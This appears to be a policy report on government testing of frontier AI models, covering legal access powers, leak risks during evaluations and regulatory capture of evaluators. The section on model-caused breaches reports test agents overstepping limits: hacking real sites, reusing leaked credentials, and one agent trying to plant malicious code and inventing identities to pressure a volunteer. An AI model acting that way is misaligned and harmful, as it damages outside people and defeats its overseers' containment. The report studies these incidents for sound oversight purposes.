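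The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of business premises as well as homes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although they can get one without evidence of a specific violation. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In the same case, it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied.

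A power to enter a data centre unannounced would be vulnerable on these grounds. A written demand for remote access to a model looks more like a subpoena, which is generally lawful if the company can challenge it before complying. Congress could allow this challenge and require a decision within a few days, since a review with no deadline could use up the whole testing window.

Free speech is the least settled of the three. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval regimes, which require developers to get government permission to release a model. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Even if it does protect models, they expect courts to accept an approval regime with proper procedures as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing rule that can delay speech. They acknowledge that the law on software as speech is unsettled,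 and one of their main precedents, a case about publishing encryption code, isn't binding. Both work for organisations concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

Mandatory testing should be easier to defend than mandatory approval, because the developer can release the model whatever the testers find. Reporting duties can be challenged as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on contested subjects. A duty to report a break-in by an AI agent is more factual and so easier to defend, though a duty to publish the company's opinion of its own model's dangers may be harder to defend.

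Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a larger obstacle to an approval regime than free speech law. Courts want clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic and political importance, so a regime based on an executive order or a broad reading of an old statute would be vulnerable in court. Ordinary rulemaking may also be too slow for AI. A statute could avoid some of that delay by setting the basic duty and letting the agency update the technical details quickly.

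### Does legal power make an evaluator independent?

The best argument that legal powers help evaluators stay independent is that they discourage companies from retaliating. A company that responded to a damaging finding by withholding its next model could face a fine under the AI Act, if the Act covered that model. The evaluator therefore has less reason to soften its findings than it would under a voluntary agreement.

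This removes one source of dependence, but an evaluator may still be unable to use its power. The unit that wields the new EU powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Across the whole AI Office, 40 people work on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The UK institute, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but still needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

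A small staff can limit what the Commission gets from its legal power, because the Commission has to specify what it wants in each decision, and a developer under compulsion may supply nothing else. The weights of a leading model, for example, are of little use without the software and the large number of chips needed to run it. The rule against constraints that impede an evaluation helps, but the Commission would have to notice a constraint and then show that it impeded the evaluation.

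Legal duties don't guarantee that companies will report incidents either. Soares reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that OpenAI failed to submit the incident report the Act required. The Commission publicly acknowledged the omission. An evaluator can fine a company for hiding an incident only after learning of it from another source.

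A legal power to demand access also doesn't settle who will decide to use it. The Commission can choose dialogue over evaluation indefinitely, and it has trade and industrial interests that its testers don't control. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models. These centres don't rely on developers' money and already have secure facilities, but they depend on the government, which would still make the final decision. A statute could concentrate authority in the same way if it let one agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

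Legislators can combine compulsion with cooperation. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it, according to Pisonero Hernández, and the Commission intends to continue its dialogues with developers. If a statute guarantees a minimum level of access, the evaluator keeps that minimum even when a company withdraws its voluntary help. But the minimum has to be enough for a real test, or the evaluator will still depend on the company's goodwill for the access it needs.

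## How access leaks and how leaks are prevented

A developer can reasonably object to deep access because the evaluator might fail to protect what it receives. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce but easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. But a developer can also use security as an excuse to refuse access it would rather not give. To tell a reasonable objection from an excuse, officials need to know what risks each kind of access carries and how much the precautions weaken the test.

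### Seven risks

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) has tried to sort these risks. Hurel and colleagues drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025, and on 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google, which has models of its own to protect, supported the work. They describe seven categories:

- Model theft: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
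- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- Safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material escapes by mistake, with no attacker involved.
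- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains a tester's password or access key.
- Access persistence: an account still works after the test has ended, and someone exploits it.

They treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

One of the examples comes close to an evaluation. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples come from elsewhere in the software industry, and some fit poorly. The example of access persistence is a contractor's folder that anyone could open on the web, which sounds more like accidental exposure. The list is a good guide to what could go wrong but gives little idea of how often evaluators cause leaks.

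Attackers have targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either case, but it regards both as near misses and has increased its spending on security.

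### The Access–Risk Matrix

The taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix shows how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. The paper's summary lists six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them. Hurel and colleagues rate the contribution "high" if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. They rate it "medium" if the access helps significantly, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

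| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Model manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
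| Tools and test environment | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They rate evaluation results among the lowest in overall risk but high for accidental exposure. The exposure risk matters to evaluators because results are the only rated item they produce themselves, and they will still hold those results long after a developer has closed their accounts.

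The ratings measure how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For example, ordinary prompting rates high for safety bypass, but every paying customer can already send prompts. An evaluator's account adds much to that risk only if it gives access to an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards.

The paper calls the ratings indicative. One of its tables links the test environment to credential compromise, but the matrix marks the same combination "not applicable". The table of recommended controls has no row for model manipulation, although that is a main danger of the access the paper considers riskiest.

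Charnock and colleagues explain how some of these leaks could happen without anyone copying a file. A tester who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A skilled attacker with access to activations and gradients might recover some of the internal parameters or, in the extreme case, the weights. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

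### What is different about a state

Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excluded government regulators and law enforcement. The UK AI Security Institute is neither a company nor a regulator, so their work doesn't directly cover it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* likewise separates access by governments from access by independent evaluators. The seven risks still apply to a state evaluator, because an attacker can use a stolen password whether it belonged to a government or a company employee. The severity ratings apply less well, because a government attracts different attackers and has its own secrets.

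Foreign intelligence services have a strong reason to target a state evaluator. If it tests every leading developer's models, it may hold material that spies would otherwise have to steal from several companies. Spies could also learn from its test questions which attacks the government fears most. The developers may be no safer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their security at roughly the third level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a well-resourced state.

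Governments have lost comparable secrets before. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2023 hackers whom the US government linked to China broke into the email of the commerce secretary, whose department houses the American testing centre.

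Sharing a developer's material between agencies adds to the risk of a leak. If five offices each had an independent 2% chance of a leak a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%. The real figures are unknown, and offices that share a network or a contractor don't fail independently. Once the first agency passes the material on, the developer may also struggle to find out who has it.

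Contractors are another risk, because governments rely on them for cloud computing, software and specialist staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. A government that shares its access with a contractor could be breached in the same way.

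Some of the taskforce's recommended controls could expose classified test material because they depend on the developer being able to watch the test. These controls include reviewing testers' queries for suspicious patterns and requiring testers to report any dual-use capability (one with both harmless and harmful uses) to the developer within a set number of hours. A state evaluator using secret questions may be unable to accept either. Even if officials remove the questions from a report, the topics tested may reveal what the government knows.

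### A fine-tuning test in three places

Suppose a government evaluator wants to know whether a capable group could train an unreleased model to give better help with a weapon. The evaluator has 2,000 unclassified training examples and 200 separate test questions, some of them classified. It asks the original model the questions, fine-tunes a copy on the examples, and asks the copy the same questions. Someone then has to delete the copy.

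This test creates new things to steal. The fine-tuned copy may be more dangerous than the original, and anyone with the 2,000 examples and some version of the model could make another. Charnock and colleagues warn that such details could help people misuse models if evaluators store them badly. The evaluator therefore has to protect or delete the training examples and results as well as the weights.

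The evaluator could receive the weights at a secure government facility, work through a restricted interface to the developer's servers, or send its staff to the developer's offices.

| | Weights sent to a government facility | Restricted interface | Work at the developer's offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model could leak | Theft in transit or from the second site, or a copy that survives deletion | Stolen login to the fine-tuned copy, or gradual extraction through queries | An insider or visitor copying files |
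| How test material could leak | Through government staff and contractors | Through the developer's logs and storage | Through the developer's computers, cameras or staff |
| What the evaluator can verify | Which file it tested, how it trained the copy, and every answer | The answers, and indirect signs that training took place | The file and the training run, as far as the developer's equipment can be trusted |

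Sending the weights to the evaluator gives it the most control. The evaluator can disconnect the machines from outside networks, keep its questions secret and record every step. The developer takes on most of the risk, because it can't confirm that the government has deleted every copy. If the machines need an outside connection, a cap on outgoing data makes theft slower. At 10 megabits a second, it would take more than 18 days to send two terabytes. The drawback for testing is mainly the time and expertise required, because a team could spend much of a 20-day testing window getting the model to run.

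With a restricted interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator can start quickly. But the evaluator has to upload its training examples, and it can't safely send the classified questions unless the developer has a way to avoid seeing them. It also can't watch the training, so if the copy performs no better than the original, the examples might not help, or a filter on the developer's side might have dropped half of them. The evaluator can partly check by mixing in a few harmless invented facts and asking the copy about them afterwards. If the copy has learned them, some training took place, but other examples may still have been dropped.

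Testers who work on the developer's premises can inspect the model's weights and follow the training run without the weights leaving the building. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms, escorts and personnel screening. These safeguards take up the developer's staff time. The testers also get less help from colleagues back home and have to use computers that the developer controls. Officials could rarely take classified questions into an ordinary company office, so on-site access suits inspecting a model's internals better than testing it with classified material.

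Splitting the test would probably work better than doing all of it in one place. The evaluator could first fine-tune the model through an interface and test it on unclassified questions, then ask for the weights at a secure facility only if the model improved a lot. Most models would never have to leave the developer's servers. But the evaluator would miss a model that improved on the classified questions and not on the unclassified ones. Wherever the test happens, fine-tuning a separate copy that no customer will use removes most of the risk of manipulation.

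Secure hardware enclaves could eventually make this choice easier. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even while working on it, so the machine's owner can't read it. It can also issue a signed statement of which software it is running. The developer could load its weights and the evaluator its questions, and neither would see the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on very large computations. Existing versions require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also don't suit open-ended work, because the parties have to agree in advance what the software may reveal. Both parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

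### Logs, time limits and clearances

Access logs record who used a model, when and for what. They deter insiders and help investigators find out what happened. A full log kept by the developer would expose a state's secret questions, while a log kept only by the evaluator would leave the developer unable to check for abuse. As a compromise, the developer can record times, accounts and the volume of data while the evaluator keeps the content. Volume alone can reveal bulk copying, but not whether a tester obtained and leaked a single dangerous answer.

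Accounts that expire automatically are an easy way to keep access from lasting longer than it should. Hurel and colleagues also recommend termination checklists and a search for dormant accounts. Expiry causes problems when a run fails on the last day, or when someone disputes a finding after the account has closed. Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers can replicate a result only if they have continuing access to the same version of the model. The developer could keep a frozen copy and reopen it on request, so that testing can continue after the original passwords expire.

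Security clearances let officials handle secret test material, and the vetting screens out some of the people most likely to leak. Getting a clearance can take months, and the rules may exclude foreign nationals with scarce technical skills. If an evaluator finds a flaw using classified questions and wants the developer to fix it, someone at the company also needs a clearance to be told about it.

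Need-to-know rules limit each person to the material their job requires. This reduces the damage any one person can do, but it also makes related findings harder to connect. A biology tester who finds a way past a safeguard may not know that a colleague in cyber testing has found the same weakness in another company's model. Outside reviewers may also be unable to check a result if they can't see how the testers got it.

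The taskforce's table of controls assigns every technical measure to the developer, nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to both parties jointly, and none to the evaluator alone. This division may suit a small company that logs in to a developer's servers, but a government that brings the weights into its own facility has to provide the technical protection itself.

### Officials' legal duties

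The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it, as it can for sharing with other agencies. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The act generally doesn't cover contractors, but the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applies to anyone who steals a trade secret, with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't let a company sue over a disclosure, although the company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

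British law protects the state's secrets more strongly than a company's. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers current and former officials and government contractors, and carries up to two years in prison. But it applies only to certain kinds of information, such as intelligence, defence, international relations and information that would help people commit crimes. It might cover a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, but almost certainly not a launch date. The National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for disclosing trade secrets, but only where there is a link to a foreign power. If an official passed a developer's training methods to a rival company, the developer would mainly have to rely on contract and the civil law of confidence.

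European Union officials have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU's founding treaties, even after they leave office. This duty covers information about businesses in particular.

These laws discourage deliberate leaks, but they do little to prevent carelessness, and no court can recover weights that are already on the internet. A year in prison is also a weak deterrent compared with what a foreign government might pay. Vague secrecy duties can also make testing worse, because an official who isn't sure what counts as a trade secret may withhold information that colleagues need.

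### When the model causes the breach

Hurel and colleagues focused on risks caused by people and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model itself. Within three months of their paper, AI agents being tested had acted against outside systems in several separate cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident on 28 July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge over 122 runs. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations or otherwise went outside the limits of the test.

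In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This suggests that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But the runs affected one another, so these figures don't reliably show how often either model would behave this way. One agent left public messages and accounts for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.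 An evaluator that tests rival models side by side therefore has to isolate them from each other as well as from the public.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. Some tasks contained errors that led the agent to treat them as impossible within the rules. The instructions named the networks it was allowed to attack but didn't say how it could use the internet. Yet agents sometimes exceeded the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute has since published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did, which its blog listed in October.

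The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

The second outside case in OpenAI's account involved Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had meant to keep its test off the internet and told the models they had no connection, but a configuration error gave them one. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It then operated the site using login details it had found. Unlike AISI, Irregular had not knowingly accepted the risk of internet access.

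Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* compares the case at Britain's AISI with earlier incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. In AISI's case, however, no agent escaped the test environment, and AISI found no attempt to attack its internal systems. METR, which AISI wants to conduct an independent review, said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

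AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

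OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, when a test must stop, and how quickly each side must report an incident. In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. That advice is sensible after the British case, because clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but only if the agent followed them.

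These precautions can also hide what a model is able to do. An agent limited to a fixed set of approved tools may fail a task that it would have completed with a tool it found online. Testers can reduce this problem by copying a large part of the internet into a closed environment, but the copy will be incomplete, and a capable model may detect that it isn't the real internet. Monitoring that stops a run too early can also hide abilities, because testers don't see what the agent would have achieved next. Evaluators should therefore report the restrictions along with the score.

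There appears to be no public case of a state evaluator leaking a developer's model or trade secrets. The July incident was a serious failure of containment, and the agents' public messages left traces of the test online, but neither AISI nor OpenAI reports that anyone obtained weights or company secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because state evaluators have had deep access for less than three years. Governments and developers would also be reluctant to announce a theft, and they might not know about one if a foreign service copied a model without setting off an alarm.

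## How dependence on developers can bend findings

An evaluator might soften a finding to keep a developer's goodwill. This may be harder to detect than the theft of a model, because a stolen copy may eventually turn up online, while outsiders may never learn that a harsher finding existed. Scholars have studied this kind of influence for decades as regulatory capture, mostly in agencies that set prices, issue licences or write rules. The British and American evaluators do none of these things, so only part of the theory applies to them.

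### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry wants from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and price-fixing. In one of his examples, American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for lorries where rail journeys were longer and lorries took less business from the railways. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

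Stigler's account fits a body that only tests less well than it fits the EU's AI Office, since the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. A testing body can't pay developers, fix prices or keep a rival off the market, but it can give a favourable result, which a company can show to customers and ministers. Such a result would be worth more if agencies made government testing a condition of sale, because companies that already worked with the testers would have an advantage over newcomers.

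Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many later writers saw an industry benefit from a rule and concluded that the industry must have caused it. A favourite piece of evidence is a letter from 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction. They require three things before anyone claims capture, which translate to an evaluator roughly as follows:

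1. a defensible account of what the evaluator should have tested and reported;
2. evidence that the actual tests or report moved away from this and towards the developer's interests;
3. evidence that the developer meant to cause the change, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

Critics often struggle to show that a regulator has been captured, because people disagree about what the public interest required. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture exceptionally demanding and notes that even Carpenter and Moss doubt that any case meets it without controversy. It may be easier to show that an evaluator has been captured. The UK AI Security Institute preregisters its tests and draft reports, so anyone with the files could compare the plan with the published version. Outsiders can do this only if the institute releases the files.

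Proving intent is harder. An evaluator might tone down a report because it fears a reaction that no one at the company has threatened or even considered. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, but the public would still get a misleading report. It therefore makes sense for an evaluator to use "capture" more broadly, and to reserve Carpenter and Moss's standard for accusations against a particular company.

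They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

### Influence that needs no threat

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. All three apply to frontier AI. They show that an evaluator is exposed to influence, but not how that influence would work, which is the more useful question.

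One way dependence on developers can bend findings is through the information they supply. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an interest group can gain control of an American agency's rulemaking by supplying more material than the staff can handle. The agency has to consider everything it receives, and groups with less money gradually drop out. According to Wagner, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

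Government evaluators have no duty to consider every document a company sends, and they complain more often of getting too little information. Too many documents could still hinder a team that has ten days to test a model. But selective information is probably the greater danger, because the evaluator can't easily tell what is missing. A developer could answer every question truthfully and still leave the testers with the wrong idea of where the model is most dangerous.

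Influence can also work through people's loyalties. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that officials more readily accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. It cites experiments in which participants gave more money to members of their own group, even when the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily, and another in which participants offered more to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. The bank's own government supervisor said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the supervisor for one of the visitors.

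Of these theories, Kwak's probably fits government evaluators best. Government testers have worked with company teams weekly and sometimes daily. The companies pay better and have the newest systems, which gives their staff high status among technical people. The AI Security Institute has described independent evaluators both as free of conflicts of interest and as constructive partners to developers. Both can be true, but a good working relationship makes a damning report more awkward to write.

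*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) relays a warning about "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees, who often share networks and ideas about AI risk. The warning mainly concerns private evaluators, but governments recruit from the same small pool of experts, and some government staff have worked for the companies.

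A shared outlook doesn't always favour the company, however. Kwak contrasts bank supervisors with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom joined because they wanted to protect the environment. Similarly, people who join an AI safety body because they are worried about AI may lean towards alarming conclusions. Developers don't necessarily dislike those conclusions. A company may be happy for a government to report that its model is extraordinarily capable, but much less happy for it to report that the model's safeguards don't work, so an evaluator that wanted to please developers wouldn't simply report low scores.

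Kwak concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Interviews can at least show what informed observers worry about. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They excluded anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

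| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Industry's high status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Those who worried about capture mostly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's followers had worried about strict rules that keep out competitors. The study is about lawmaking, so its counts don't show how often these kinds of influence occur in testing. Agenda-setting and information management apply most readily to testing, because a developer can influence which risks seem worth testing and what the testers know about the model.

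### When silence pays

Fear of losing access can affect even an evaluator that has no sympathy for the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry resources and feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing future access. A small repeated game shows when this pressure would be strong enough to keep an evaluator quiet.

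Suppose access is worth A to the evaluator in each testing period, and it values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is less than 1. Access from the next period onwards is then worth:

δA + δ²A + δ³A + … = δA/(1−δ)

The evaluator now has an adverse finding. Publishing it is worth B, but there is a probability p that the developer responds by ending access permanently. The expected loss is p times the value of future access, so the evaluator publishes only if:

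B > p × δA/(1−δ)

Suppose publishing a finding is worth B = 5 to an evaluator, each period of access is worth A = 2, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. Future access is then worth 18. If the evaluator thinks publishing carries a 40% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 7.2, which is more than 5, so it stays silent. At 10%, the expected loss is 1.8, so it publishes. The threshold is about 28%, where the expected loss equals the value of publishing.

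Small changes to the situation can reverse the result:

| Situation | Expected loss | Decision when B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing all access permanently | 7.2 | Stay silent |
| 10% chance of losing all access permanently | 1.8 | Publish |
| 40% chance of losing all access for five periods | 2.9 | Publish |
| 40% chance of permanently losing one of five equally valuable developers | 1.4 | Publish |

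An evaluator that works with several developers is therefore harder to silence, unless it expects them to withdraw access together. An evaluator that plans for the long term, normally a virtue in government, has more reason to stay quiet because it places more value on future access. If δ falls to 0.8, that access is worth only 8, and the evaluator publishes even at a 40% risk.

The game leaves out the harm a developer would suffer by withdrawing, including bad publicity, angry officials and the loss of the testers' help. If withdrawing would hurt the developer more than the finding would, a threat to withdraw isn't credible and p should be low. But a developer might accept that harm once to warn every other evaluator.

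It also treats publication as all or nothing, when an evaluator can choose milder words. Suppose a softened report is worth 4 instead of 5 and carries a 5% risk of losing access, so its expected net value is 4 − 0.9, or 3.1. If the full report carries a 40% risk, its expected net value is −2.2. Silence is worth 0, so the softened report is the best choice. Softening seems a more realistic worry than outright suppression, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect.

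The evaluator could also tell the developer and ministers privately, which may get the flaw fixed with little risk to access but leaves the public uninformed. Treating A as fixed also obscures how access can lose its value. Access is useful to the public because it leads to fixes, better decisions or honest reports. As an evaluator gives up more of these to keep its access, that access becomes less useful to the public, though it may still matter to the evaluator's budget and prestige.

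### Where a developer can affect a test

The numbers in the game are invented, and nobody has measured how likely a developer is to retaliate. The documented cases mostly concern a developer's control over whether and how a test takes place.

The best-known early case is from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of new models. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the UK institute access to their next models, and that Anthropic had not yet let it test a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

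Access then improved without any new law, and by the end of the year both Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute test a model before release. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The developers' decisions determined which models the institute could examine, but these reports contain no evidence that those decisions changed its conclusions about the models it did examine.

Late delivery can affect an evaluator's conclusions indirectly by limiting its choice of methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) discusses audits in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to veto negative results. It cites research suggesting that such conditions favour quick, quantitative methods over slower studies of how people use a system. A state evaluator has its own budget, but a short testing window also pushes it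 towards quick methods. The UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had time for little beyond the automated tests that it says give low confidence. This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted a shallow test, since developers also rush their own staff before a launch.

Developers' influence on which risks get tested is harder to judge. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophic risk lets developers set the agenda and draws attention away from common harms, such as those from AI tools that screen job applicants. Their argument is stronger for private evaluators, whose work often depends on what a company will commission. Governments have their own reasons to test for weapons and cyberattacks, and they hold secret knowledge about both, so agreement between a developer and an intelligence agency that a risk matters doesn't alone show which influenced the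 other.

Developers' influence may be hardest to see when they help with elicitation. A company's engineers know which prompts, tools and settings get the best work from their model. If they don't share a useful technique, the evaluator may report a score that is too low and never learn why. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example when a busy engineer answers only the question asked.

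The institute also asks for the company's internal results to calibrate its own. This is sensible because a large gap can expose a broken test. But testers will look for mistakes when a score surprises them, and they may look less hard when it matches the company's. Over many tests, this would pull the evaluator's scores towards the company's even if everyone acted in good faith. Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording their own scores before they see the company's.

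A developer can influence a report's wording most directly when it reviews the draft. It can correct errors, but it can also argue for softer language, such as replacing "failed" with "showed room for improvement". In the clearest public example, METR, a private evaluator, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said that none of its other published reports had this condition. The condition gave OpenAI the power to change or block the report, but the disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI used that power to weaken a finding.

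State evaluators have published less about how they decide how to word their findings. In May 2024 the UK institute reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colours, so customers couldn't tell which products the finding applied to. The institute may have withheld the names to keep the companies' cooperation, to avoid guiding attackers or for some other reason.

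Sometimes the developer describes the findings itself. Much of what the public knows about government tests comes from companies' system cards and blog posts, where the company decides what to include. The public learned from Anthropic, for example, that the American centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's summary may be accurate, but readers can't check which reservations the testers expressed.

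### How strong is the evidence?

An evaluator can lack independence even if there has been no scandal. Adan and colleagues offer a useful test, which is whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue across model releases, and run adversarial tests without risking their access. For unreleased closed models, the UK institute can't freely choose what to test or count on access to the next release. The public record doesn't show how freely it can publish. It has much more freedom with open-weight models, since no company can take the weights back.

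These limits give developers an opportunity to influence findings, but they don't prove that any developer has done so. There appears to be no public case of a state evaluator changing a conclusion at a developer's request. That is only limited evidence that developers haven't influenced findings, because such requests would normally be made in private, and an evaluator could censor itself without being asked.

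The better evidence against capture is what evaluators have reported. The UK institute has repeatedly reported safety gaps and cheating. After its own agents went out of control in July 2026, it named the two models responsible, both from companies it depended on for access. A thoroughly captured body would have tried to avoid naming them. But the agents had targeted real people and organisations, so staying silent would have been hard to justify and perhaps impossible.

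Developers have also acted on what government testers told them, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. These benefits came from close technical work, and a more distant evaluator might not have achieved them. The public would have been worse off without the testing, so it is hard to argue that the testing suffers from strong capture.

However, most of these successes concern flaws that the company could fix easily and then take credit for fixing. There is no public example of a state evaluator concluding that a regular partner's unreleased model was too dangerous to sell, which would be a harder test of independence. Perhaps no model has deserved that verdict, or evaluators have given such warnings privately.

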